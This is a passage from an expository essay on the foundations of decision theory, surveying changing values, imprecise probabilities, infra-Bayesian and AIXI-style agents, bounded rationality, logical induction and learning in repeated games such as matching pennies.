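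The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a simpler example. Someone is about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believes that every such coin has a lion on its tails side, so her credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in the lion. She then learns that a few of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead, and she gives Stonehenge a credence of 0.1. If she keeps her credences in heads and the lion equal, each becomes 0.45, which is absurd for heads because she knows the coin is fair. She should keep heads at 0.5 and lower the lion to 0.4.

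A defender can say that the rule works for the coin if the agent holds the ratio of heads to tails fixed and then splits tails in two. In the affair case, the man could first add the new possibility and then reconsider his evidence. Both replies seem fair, but they require the agent to decide which old opinions the discovery leaves unchanged, and the rule was supposed to settle that. Steele and Stefánsson think there is no general answer, because a discovery can make it hard to separate old opinions from new ones.

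### Choosing for someone with other values

Even a complete list of outcomes would not be enough if the agent's values will change. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people deciding whether to have a first child can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't give it a utility on that basis. Parenthood may also change what they care about, which leaves them unsure whether to go by their current preferences or the ones they would have as parents. Paul suggests that they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

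Richard Pettigrew defends a version of expected utility theory in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats the first problem as ordinary uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can consider several possible utilities and give each a credence, using what she hears from parents. For the second problem, he proposes that she value a life at the weighted average of the utilities that her different selves would give it:

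V(life) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Uᵢ(life)

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of one of her selves and wᵢ is the weight she gives that self. Suppose she now values a life with a child at 4 and a life without one at 6. If she had a child, she would come to value that life at 9, and if she didn't, she would come to value her childless life at 5. With equal weights on her present and future selves, having a child has a value of 6.5 and not having one has a value of 5.5. If her present self gets a weight of 0.8 and her future self 0.2, having a child has a value of 5.0 and not having one has a value of 5.8.

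The answer therefore depends on the weights, which the axioms of expected utility theory don't determine. Pettigrew allows her to give more weight to selves with whom she has more in common. Averaging the utilities of different selves also requires a common scale. A utility function has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying all of the future parent's utilities by ten wouldn't change that parent's preferences but could reverse the decision. Pettigrew discusses ways to match the scales of different selves, much as other philosophers discuss how to compare the welfare of different people. His reply shows that the formula is compatible with changing values, but most of the difficulty moves to choosing the weights and scales. Someone torn about having a child may find those choices no easier than the original decision.

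In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and colleagues go further and doubt that even a settled ranking of outcomes captures what a person values. A ranking may show that she would rather hear a painful truth than a kind lie, without showing what she means by honesty or why it matters to her. They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that some values may not be comparable, which would leave gaps in the ranking. They recommend that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for it that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant.

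Economists who treat utility as a summary of a person's preferences would expect it to leave out her reasons for them. The summary is enough when she has already ranked the options. But a machine acting for her will meet options she has never considered, and her reasons are then the best guide to what she would want.

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, makes the related complaint that in the usual model the environment changes over time but the agent's policy doesn't. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a person's goals from her behaviour and usually assumes they stay the same. A machine that learned a girl's values this way when she was ten might still be serving those values when she was thirty. Flint also thinks the model misleads designers. If they assume that an AI system must run one unchanging policy, they may believe they have to solve every philosophical problem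 before switching it on, and overlook designs that people could keep correcting.

The formal reply is that a policy covers every history an agent might have, so it can include learning. "Practise the violin for a year, then choose whichever music you have come to love" is one fixed policy for someone whose tastes change. But this reply covers only changes that follow from what the agent observes and does, not a hardware fault or an engineer rewriting the program. Flint considers adding actions that alter the policy, but says that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems about learning no longer apply.

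### When every hypothesis may be false

An agent that learns by Bayes' rule normally needs to give some positive probability to the way the world really works, a condition called a grain of truth. If all its hypotheses are false, it may grow increasingly confident in a bad one. Some theorists therefore replace the single credence function with a set of them, an approach known as imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods and aversion to risk.

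The classic example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In one version, it contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and also on "black or white" than on "red or white". No single set of credences fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

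A set of credences does fit. The set can include every mixture the urn might contain, so that the probability of red is always 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. An agent then values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set. With a prize worth 30, a bet on red is worth 10 and a bet on black is worth 0, while "black or white" is worth 20 and "red or white" is worth 10. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule, called max-min, in 1989.

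Max-min can be extremely cautious, because it can reject an option that does badly under just one member of the set. Binmore prefers to take a weighted average of the lowest and highest probabilities. With equal weights, black gets the average of 0 and 2/3, which is 1/3, so it is as good a bet as red. Putting more weight on the lowest probability makes red the better bet again. Someone has to choose these weights, as with the weights for Pettigrew's selves.

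Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies the max-min idea to agents that learn over time. Each of the agent's hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose an agent has to guess a long string of zeros and ones in which every second digit is 0 and the others come from a process too complex for it to model. If an ordinary Bayesian's hypotheses each describe the whole string, they may all be false. An infra-Bayesian can adopt the hypothesis that every second digit is 0 and the others could be anything. It then guesses 0 for every second digit and tosses a coin for each of the others. It can expect to get three in four right however the process works, as long as the digits it produces are independent of the coin tosses.

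Theorems of this kind guarantee that if one of the partial hypotheses is true, the agent will in the long run do at least about as well as the worst case that hypothesis allows. Appel and Kosoy proved such results for a broad class of learning problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). When an agent learns, discarding the histories that didn't happen can change which case is worst and lead the agent to abandon a good plan. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping track of the utility they would have received in those histories.

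This is probably the best answer so far to the objection that an agent can't have a true model of a world larger than itself. But the agent still needs a true partial hypothesis, and a vague one guarantees very little. The hypothesis that anything could happen, for example, is always true but doesn't help the agent choose.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) applies sets of probabilities to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of what comes next can therefore add up to less than 1. Theorists have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and suggest treating the missing probability as total ignorance instead.

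To do so, they form the set of all probability distributions that fill in the missing part in some way, and take the lowest expected utility in the set. The Choquet integral calculates this directly. For utilities that are never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability, by the agent's incomplete lights, that the utility u is at least b. If no probability is missing, this is just expected utility.

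One of their examples shows how much the interpretation matters. At each step the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but each time it chooses 2 there is an even chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on, so always choosing 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent should choose 1. If stopping means ignorance, and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should choose 2. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the two interpretations agree, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 at every step, which is worth the same as death.

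Wyeth and Hutter also let AIXI pursue almost any goal, whereas the original could only maximise reward. The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that differences in the distant future matter less and less. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

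They describe their analysis as exploratory, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The new agent is also as uncomputable as the original. But AIXI shows what an agent would need to avoid unawareness. All its observations are strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and it considers every computable pattern in them, so it would already have given some probability to the unusual string that too much salt produces. A finite agent can also list the alphabet, but it can't check all the patterns.

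### Doing without a fixed core

All these replies keep a formal core and loosen part of it. The researcher Sahil thinks no fixed core is adequate. He calls his alternative "live theory" and describes it as artefacts "with adaptivity beyond formal variables/parameters". An ordinary theory has a fixed structure with variables to fill in. Everyone who uses expected utility theory, for instance, fills in credences and utilities within the same structure.

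The website of Sahil's project, Groundless, illustrates live theory with conference invitations. An organiser can send everyone the same email with only the first name changed, or can give a language model informal instructions and have it write each guest a different letter. In live theory, a researcher would similarly write down an insight informally, as a "theory-prompt". An AI system would then combine it with someone's description of a particular problem to produce a formal model for that case. Groundless gives deception as an example of a concept that no single formal definition can capture. Sahil objects to the search for "cores" and "invariants" because it can deal only with what different cases have in common.

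Supporters cite *Inflation is Conflict*, a paper by the economists Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning. It traces inflation to conflict over relative prices and develops the idea in several different models. The idea is a good example of an insight that no single formal model fully captures. But each model is fixed and explicit, so other economists can check it.

Live theory is not yet precise enough to test in that way. *Scaling what used not to scale*, a sympathetic account, concedes that the theory barely exists at the moment. *Visualizing a platform for live world models* presents a prototype tool for modifying causal models and translating between them. Abram Demski wrote *What, if not agency?* because people kept trying and failing to understand Sahil's work, which he finds important but doesn't entirely agree with.

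The main difficulty is knowing what would count as evidence against the idea. If an AI system produced a poor model of deception, a supporter could blame the prompt or the system. A fairer test would fix the prompt in advance, collect cases its author had not seen, and compare the resulting models with a single fixed definition. Even if live theory did better, the model it produced for a given case could well be an expected utility model, with its own list of states and outcomes. The AI system would then be choosing the small world, and Savage had no rule for making that choice.

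## What is rational for an agent that cannot compute the best choice?

Even an agent with a full list of options and settled values may be unable to find the best option in time. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives the example of a backpacker who can carry a total weight of 265 and has ten items to choose from.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
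| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

She might start with the items that have the most value for their weight and keep adding items until nothing more fits. That gives her items 1 to 5, which are worth 322 together. She has room for another 42, but the lightest item left weighs 43. The best choice is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375.

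The backpacker knows every item's value and weight, so her difficulty is the number of combinations rather than uncertainty of the usual kind. Ten items can be combined in 1,024 ways, and each further item doubles the total. With 60 items, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years. Heylighen also appeals to this kind of growth in his argument against ideal maximisers. Theories of bounded rationality are attempts to work out what an agent should do when its time, information and computing power are limited.

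### What the hardness results show

There are better methods than checking every combination. If the weights are whole numbers and the limit is as low as 265, a table of about 16,000 entries is enough to solve the problem for 60 items. But the general packing problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved.

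The reasoning under uncertainty that an agent does before choosing can also be NP-hard. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, cite proofs that working out probabilities when many uncertain facts depend on one another is NP-hard, and so is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence.

Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. A proof of NP-hardness is about methods that have to work for every case of every size, so it doesn't show that the cases people usually meet are hard. The difficulty also depends on what the agent wants. A backpacker who only wanted to carry as many items as possible could always do so by packing the lightest first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a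 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara, who showed that agents with certain simple utility functions can choose rationally in polynomial time, while for a large class of other utility functions no tractable way of choosing obeys the axioms.

Still, people do run into these limits. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants had five minutes to solve each of several packing problems with 10 to 12 items. The researchers rated a problem's difficulty by how many items someone must place correctly before the value-for-weight method will complete the best combination. For the backpacker above, the number is three, because the method always adds item 1 if it can. About 77% of participants found the best combination when the number was zero, but only 7% did when it was four, even though they put more effort into the harder problems.

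### Why acting "as if" is no easier

When expected utility theory is used for prediction, it covers only behaviour, so the difficulty of the calculation may seem irrelevant. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argue this way. Just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, people need methods that work but don't need to do the calculations that would show why.

Van Rooij and colleagues reply that NP-hardness is a property of the mapping from problems to answers, whatever produces the answers. If someone chose the best combination in every packing problem, however large, something in her would be solving an NP-hard problem quickly, even if the process were unconscious or ran on neurons. Evolution might have stored some answers in her brain, but only for a limited number of problems, and people cope with endlessly many new ones. Saying that she uses a rule of thumb doesn't help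 either. If the rule's answers differ from the theory's in infinitely many cases, her choices follow the rule rather than the theory.

This is a convincing argument against a perfect as-if maximiser, but it does not rule out one that is perfect only within limits. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for such limits. A problem that is intractable in general may be tractable under normal conditions, just as birds can fly in ordinary weather but not in every storm. Under those conditions, a person and an ideal maximiser could choose alike, which resembles Gigerenzer's claim that a simple rule can suit its environment. Whether everyday problems are tractable in this way is an open question. Bossaerts and colleagues note that many of the real-world cases researchers have examined turned out to be hard.

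An agent can also settle for a choice that is nearly the best. In the packing problem, the backpacker can round the values. This coarser description lets her work with a much smaller table, and a theorem limits how much value she can lose. But many other problems allow no such guarantee. Estimating the probabilities of many linked facts to within a reasonable margin is NP-hard, as is computing them exactly. Finding an explanation nearly as probable as the best one is also NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues say that problems that are hard to solve but easy to approximate are the exception, and that anyone who relies on approximation has to show that it is possible in the case at hand. Without a guarantee, a coarser description is just another small world, and adding detail can change which choice looks best, as it did each time for the walker with the umbrella.

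### Taking the first good offer

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described the idea he named satisficing the following year. The chooser has an aspiration level, the least she would find satisfactory, and takes the first option that meets it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In each of two positions, he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won game, checking the replies that might spoil it, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

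His other main example is selling a house. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the third day she has to take whatever she is offered, which will be $15,000 on average. So on the second day she should accept any offer above $15,000. This gives her an average of $16,250 if she reaches the second day, so on the first day she should accept only offers above $16,250. She will then get $16,953 on average. If she instead accepts the first offer above $15,000, she will average $16,875, which is only $78 less. If she holds out for $19,000 on the first two days, she will average $15,855.

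To work out the best plan, the seller needs to know how likely every future offer is. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. This needs far less information, but how well it works depends on her starting price and how fast she adjusts it.

Simon distinguished satisficing from optimising with the effort of searching included, which is how an economist might describe it. He argued that people usually don't know how much effort a search will take. If they tried to find out, they would also have to decide how much effort to put into finding out.

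### Deciding how to decide

In 1967, Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with expected utility theory only by computing the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. This is because the theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox.

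Thinking about how to think also takes time and effort. The backpacker could compare methods of packing before she uses one. But that comparison could be harder than the packing, so perhaps she should first decide how to compare methods, and so on without end.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that the regress stops in a mathematical sense. He starts with the available actions, adds every way of thinking about which to take, then every way of thinking about those, and continues beyond any finite number of steps. Eventually he reaches a set of options that another round leaves unchanged. This sequence is the theorist's way of describing all the options the agent perceives, including every way of thinking further, and she doesn't go through it herself. She takes whichever option seems best to her.

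Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that these descriptions have less and less to do with the problem a limited agent faces. He doesn't think satisficing stops the regress either, since the agent can also deliberate about where to set the aspiration level. His solution is to judge each level of decision separately. Consider a traveller who wants a hotel room for less than $150 within five miles of a conference, and takes the first one that qualifies. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Thorstad would say that her method was rational, because it saved her time and usually works well, but that her booking was irrational. Both judgements use expected utility, and neither depends on an endless series of further judgements.

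That seems the right way to assess the traveller, but it is less useful to an engineer, who has to decide how much thinking to build into a machine.

### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), take the engineer's point of view. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better in the same environment:

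l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V measures how well things go when the machine runs program l in environment E. The standard applies to the program, not to each act. It differs from the older aim of writing programs that eventually reach the right answer, which a chess program might meet while taking 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

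One of their illustrations is a mail-sorting machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one letter arrives each second. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, so it misses every other letter and correctly sorts only 49.5% of the mail. A quick program takes one second per letter and correctly sorts 90%. If these are the only two programs the machine can run, the quick one is bounded optimal, even though it gets some letters wrong that the careful one would have got right.

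The sorting machine escapes the regress because it never considers how long to think. But somebody has to find the best program for it, which can be harder than anything the program will do. Russell and Subramanian find such programs for a simple class of machines. They also define a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

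The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply a similar idea, called resource rationality, to people. A person is resource-rational if, of all the ways her brain could think, she uses the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to time and effort. She needn't work out which way that is, because evolution and experience may have already shaped her to use it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* objects that this only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution, which would have to find the best design for a mind. This is a strong objection to the claim that people make the best possible use of their brains. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that they make fairly good use of them, but that claim needs evidence for each task separately.

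### Betting on what one could work out

Limited computing power affects credences as well as choices. The laws of probability require an agent to give logically equivalent statements the same credence, but a limited agent may not have noticed the equivalence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that such an agent can meet.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, describes the standard using an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Roughly, its credences are acceptable if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

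Suppose a share pays $1 if a particular binary digit of π is 1, and the agent prices such shares at 40 cents for a long series of remote digits. If half the digits are 1s, a trader who buys every share will gain an average of 10 cents per share for as long as the agent keeps that price. So the price has to settle at 50 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the standard, and proved that it learns to predict many patterns in mathematics long before it could check the individual cases.

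The result shows that sensible credences don't require unlimited computing power, but it reveals little about how much they do require. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimate of the computation an agent will need for a particular task.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do something similar for choices. Their agent makes a long series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It also has a collection of hypotheses about what to do, which are easiest to picture as advisers. In each round, every adviser recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

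- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If an adviser goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing him by taking his advice. It can go on rejecting him only if the rewards in those tests fall short of his promises by a total that grows without limit.

In each round of the earlier bet on the digits of π, the agent chooses between the next in a series of remote binary digits and a sum x that changes from round to round. One adviser always recommends x and promises x. Following him always yields what he promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting him, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another adviser always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5, which is more than he promises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. Further advisers recommend the digit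 and promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and x, and since it can't keep overestimating, it must earn at least that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and taking x when x is above 0.5, except in rounds too rare to affect the average. Offered a sure 0.6, for example, the agent will learn to take it, whereas the standard theory could only prescribe computing the digit.

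The agent in this theory has only its estimates, its advisers and their records, with no credences about states of the world. The theory requires little of the agent, but its guarantee covers only the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet. Their agent also considers only the immediate reward from each decision. It has to keep testing advisers that promise high rewards, which would be a bad policy where a single mistake could be fatal.

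### When precision has a price

Another approach, information-theoretic bounded rationality, makes it costly for an agent to depart from its habits. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun are among the researchers who developed it. The agent chooses each act with a probability of

P(a) = P₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z

where P₀(a) is how likely it was to choose the act before deliberating, U(a) is the act's utility and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is higher when deliberation is cheaper. Suppose there are two acts, equally likely at first, with utilities of 1 and 0. If β is 0, the agent can't afford to deliberate and chooses the better act 50% of the time. If β is 2, exp(2 × 1) is about 7.39 and exp(2 × 0) is 1, so it chooses the better act 7.39/8.39 = 88% of the time.

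These probabilities maximise expected utility minus a penalty for deliberating. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.

| β | Chance of choosing the better act | Cost | Expected utility minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

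With β at 2, an agent that made sure of choosing the better act every time would lose 0.35 and be left with 0.65. If it accepted some mistakes, it would be left with 0.72. If the agent's habits made it only 10% likely to choose the better act to begin with, it ends up choosing it 45% of the time.

The model still depends on how someone lists the options. If they list the worse act as two separate acts, and all three acts start out equally likely, the chance of choosing the better one falls from 88% to 79%, though nothing in the world has changed.

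Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, departs further from expected utility because it treats wanting something as a kind of prediction. As the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report. When a prediction is wrong, a person can either change the prediction or change the world to match it. If she predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea, she can make this true by picking one up. Evolution has fixed some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, and because these never change, they work as goals. From them she learns other predictions, such as that she will be wearing a sweater when it is cold outside.

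Kulveit says that neuroscientists largely accept that the brain predicts its inputs, but disagree about whether the same process guides action. He also suspects that attempts to extend the theory to all living things are too ambitious. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the old point that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires lead people to change the world. A prediction that the agent never revises does look like a desire. One can turn such fixed predictions into a utility function by giving more utility to the outcomes predicted more firmly, so the theory may be closer to expected utility theory than it appears.

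### Rescue or replacement?

Several of these theories use expected utility to evaluate something other than acts. Russell and Subramanian apply it to programs, and Lieder and Griffiths apply it to ways of thinking. This preserves the theory as a standard but weakens it as a prediction, because an agent running the best program for its machine may still make individual choices that break the axioms. Satisficing and bounded inductive rationality depart further from expected utility, since neither requires credences about every state of the world.

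The theories also answer different questions. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between research on how a limited agent should best depart from the ideal and research on what a computational procedure can do at all. The best departure may be useless if no procedure can carry it out. Bossaerts and colleagues make this criticism of theories in which the brain allocates its effort optimally, because many of these theories require the brain to solve further intractable problems.

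A more basic worry is that these theories may be impossible to refute. If the traveller books a poor room, a theorist can say that she found searching burdensome, and if she searches all day, he can say that she didn't. With enough freedom to choose the size of this burden, he can make any behaviour look optimal. Bales showed that a suitable utility function can do the same.

The remedy is to estimate the agent's computational limits from one set of choices and use the estimate to predict another. Suppose someone chooses the better of two equally familiar acts 88% of the time when their utilities differ by 1. This implies that β, the sensitivity of her choices to differences in utility, is 2. If β stays the same, she should choose the better act 98% of the time when the utilities differ by 2. If she does so only 80% of the time, the prediction has failed. The theorist can reply that β changed,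 but then he must explain why in a way that predicts something new, such as how often she would choose the better act if she had more time.

*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that such failures are a good reason to build optimal models. A gap between a model and people's behaviour can reveal an unknown limit of the mind. Adding that limit gives a new model, which will have gaps of its own. Hard computational problems already show such a gap. Bossaerts, in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of research and finds that people neither handle uncertainty from computational complexity as rational decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid it. So particular models can fail, and some have. The broader claim that people make the best use of limited minds is much harder to test, because a theorist can always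 suggest another limit.

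## Can agents that learn about one another also choose optimally?

Even agents with unlimited computing power can have trouble predicting one another. The walker can learn how often it rains because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. But if she plays a game against someone who is studying her, his behaviour will change as hers does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that standard reinforcement learning, in which a system does more of whatever earned rewards in the past, assumes an environment that stays the same. That assumption is false when the environment includes other learners. They are also hard to predict because their behaviour depends partly on their predictions of the agent, which depend on its predictions of them, and so on.

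### Two pennies

Suppose that once a day Ann and Ben each put down a penny at the same moment, heads or tails up. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the coins match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. Each expects the other to repeat yesterday's move and chooses the best response to it.

| Day | Ann expects | Ben expects | Ann plays | Ben plays | Who was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
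| 1 | – | – | heads | heads | – |
| 2 | heads | heads | heads | tails | Ann |
| 3 | tails | heads | tails | tails | Ben |
| 4 | tails | tails | tails | heads | Ann |
| 5 | heads | tails | heads | heads | Ben |

Day 5 is the same as day 1, so the cycle starts again. From day 2 on, exactly one of them is wrong each day. Ann plays the side she thinks Ben is more likely to play, and Ben plays the side he thinks Ann is less likely to play, so each wins when they have guessed right. Only one of them can win, so better methods of prediction wouldn't make them both right.

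Now suppose Ann works out that Ben's rule amounts to playing the opposite of her last move. She can beat it every day by alternating between heads and tails. But once she does this, Ben will soon notice the pattern and drop his rule to take advantage of it, so what she learned about him will no longer be true.

Ann and Ben can solve this problem by each tossing a fair coin. Each then knows the other's policy, though not how the other's coin will land, and neither can gain by changing policy. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are all best responses to one another. But if Ben tosses a fair coin, heads and tails have the same expected utility for Ann. Expected utility theory allows her to toss a coin too, but gives her no reason to prefer that to playing heads every day.

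### When learning works

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that learning can succeed when two players play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows her own payoffs, starts with credences about the other's policy, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected utility, with later rewards counting for less. If each gives some positive probability to the other's real policy (here called a "grain of truth"), both eventually predict the course of the game accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

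The probability can be tiny because each observation multiplies the odds. Suppose Ann gives one chance in a million to Ben's real policy, which fixes all his moves in advance, and otherwise thinks he chooses each day's move by tossing a fair coin. Each move he makes has probability 1 under the real policy and 1/2 under the coin hypothesis, so the odds in favour of the real policy double every day. After 20 days the two hypotheses are about equally likely. After 30 days the odds favour the real policy by about a thousand to one.

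Kalai and Lehrer also gave an example in which the condition holds. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each would do better by defecting. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some round (perhaps the tenth, perhaps never) and then defect for good, or defect earlier if their opponent does so first. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close, and then defect first. That policy is one of those the players consider possible, so each player's beliefs can include what the other is actually doing.

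The players learn only about what happens. According to the reference article *Belief Learning*, Ann may be wrong forever about how Ben would react to a move she never makes. Patient players can also settle into a great many equilibria, some of which are bad for everyone.

It is harder to explain where suitable beliefs would come from. Ben's policy is his best response to his beliefs about Ann. For Ann to give that policy positive probability, her beliefs must cover responses to beliefs about her, including beliefs about how she responds to him. Kalai and Lehrer assume that the players have such beliefs.

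### Why open-mindedness isn't enough

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether players could get suitable beliefs just by keeping an open mind. In one of his examples, each player of matching pennies gives some probability to each of three policies the other might follow: heads every day, tails every day, and a fair coin flip every day. If Ben followed any of the three, Ann would learn to predict him, and he could learn to predict her in the same way.

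But optimising players won't follow any of the three. Suppose both play heads on the first day, so Ann wins. She can now rule out "tails every day", which makes heads her best choice from then on. Ben can rule it out too, so he switches to tails for good. His first tails rules out "heads every day", so Ann becomes certain that he is tossing a coin, and against a coin she has no reason to stop playing heads. She therefore loses every day after the first. Even after twenty tails in a row she still believes he is tossing a coin, because she has no other hypothesis left. Whatever the opening moves, the player who wins on the first day loses on every later one.

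One might add Ann's actual policy, "repeat Ben's first move forever", to the policies that Ben considers. But that can change his best response, which Ann may then have failed to consider. Nachbar proved that in a large class of games no amount of adding will help, as long as the sets of policies are what he calls neutral. Roughly, this means that:

- the sets do not depend on the payoffs;
- they treat the two players alike, and the available moves alike;
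- if they contain a policy, they also contain trivial variants of it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped;
- giving a player more possible moves never shrinks her set;
- for every policy that randomises, they contain one that doesn't and that uses only moves the first might have made.

The set of policies that depend only on the last ten days is neutral, and so is the set of all policies that a computer program could carry out.

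The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant policy, meaning one that is never worse than another and sometimes better. If the players care little enough about the future, no beliefs allow both of them to learn to predict the course of play, whichever policies in the sets they follow, and also to find a best response within their own sets. In many games, including matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, this is true however patient they are. According to the published abstract, each player in such games chooses a policy that the other was certain he would not choose.

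The proof relies on an opponent that Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any policy of Ann's that doesn't randomise, Ben could have a policy that plays the opposite of her move every day. His policy is a trivial variant of hers, so if hers is in a neutral set, his is too. If Ann could learn to predict him, she would see each day that she was about to lose and would change her move, so her original policy wasn't a best response.

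Considering every possible policy doesn't help Ann either. Whatever method she uses to predict Ben, his policy could be to play heads whenever it gives heads a probability of a half or less, and tails otherwise. Her predictions would then be off by at least a half every day.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks the players to learn too much. Suppose Ann and Ben both win when their coins match. An evil twin who always mismatched Ann would hurt himself, so she doesn't need to be able to predict him. Norman requires only that players can learn to predict the play that their own optimal policies produce, and shows that this is possible in many coordination games. In matching pennies, the evil twin wins by mismatching her, so the conflict between learning and choosing optimally remains.

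### Cones, shakes and exact ties

If Ann and Ben chose by tossing coins, they would be predictable in the relevant sense, because each could learn the other's probabilities. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show why exact optimisers will almost never toss coins. In their version of matching pennies, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone if both play heads and a milk shake if both play tails. Ann buys Ben a Coke if she plays heads and he plays tails, and a bag of chips if she plays tails and he plays heads. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

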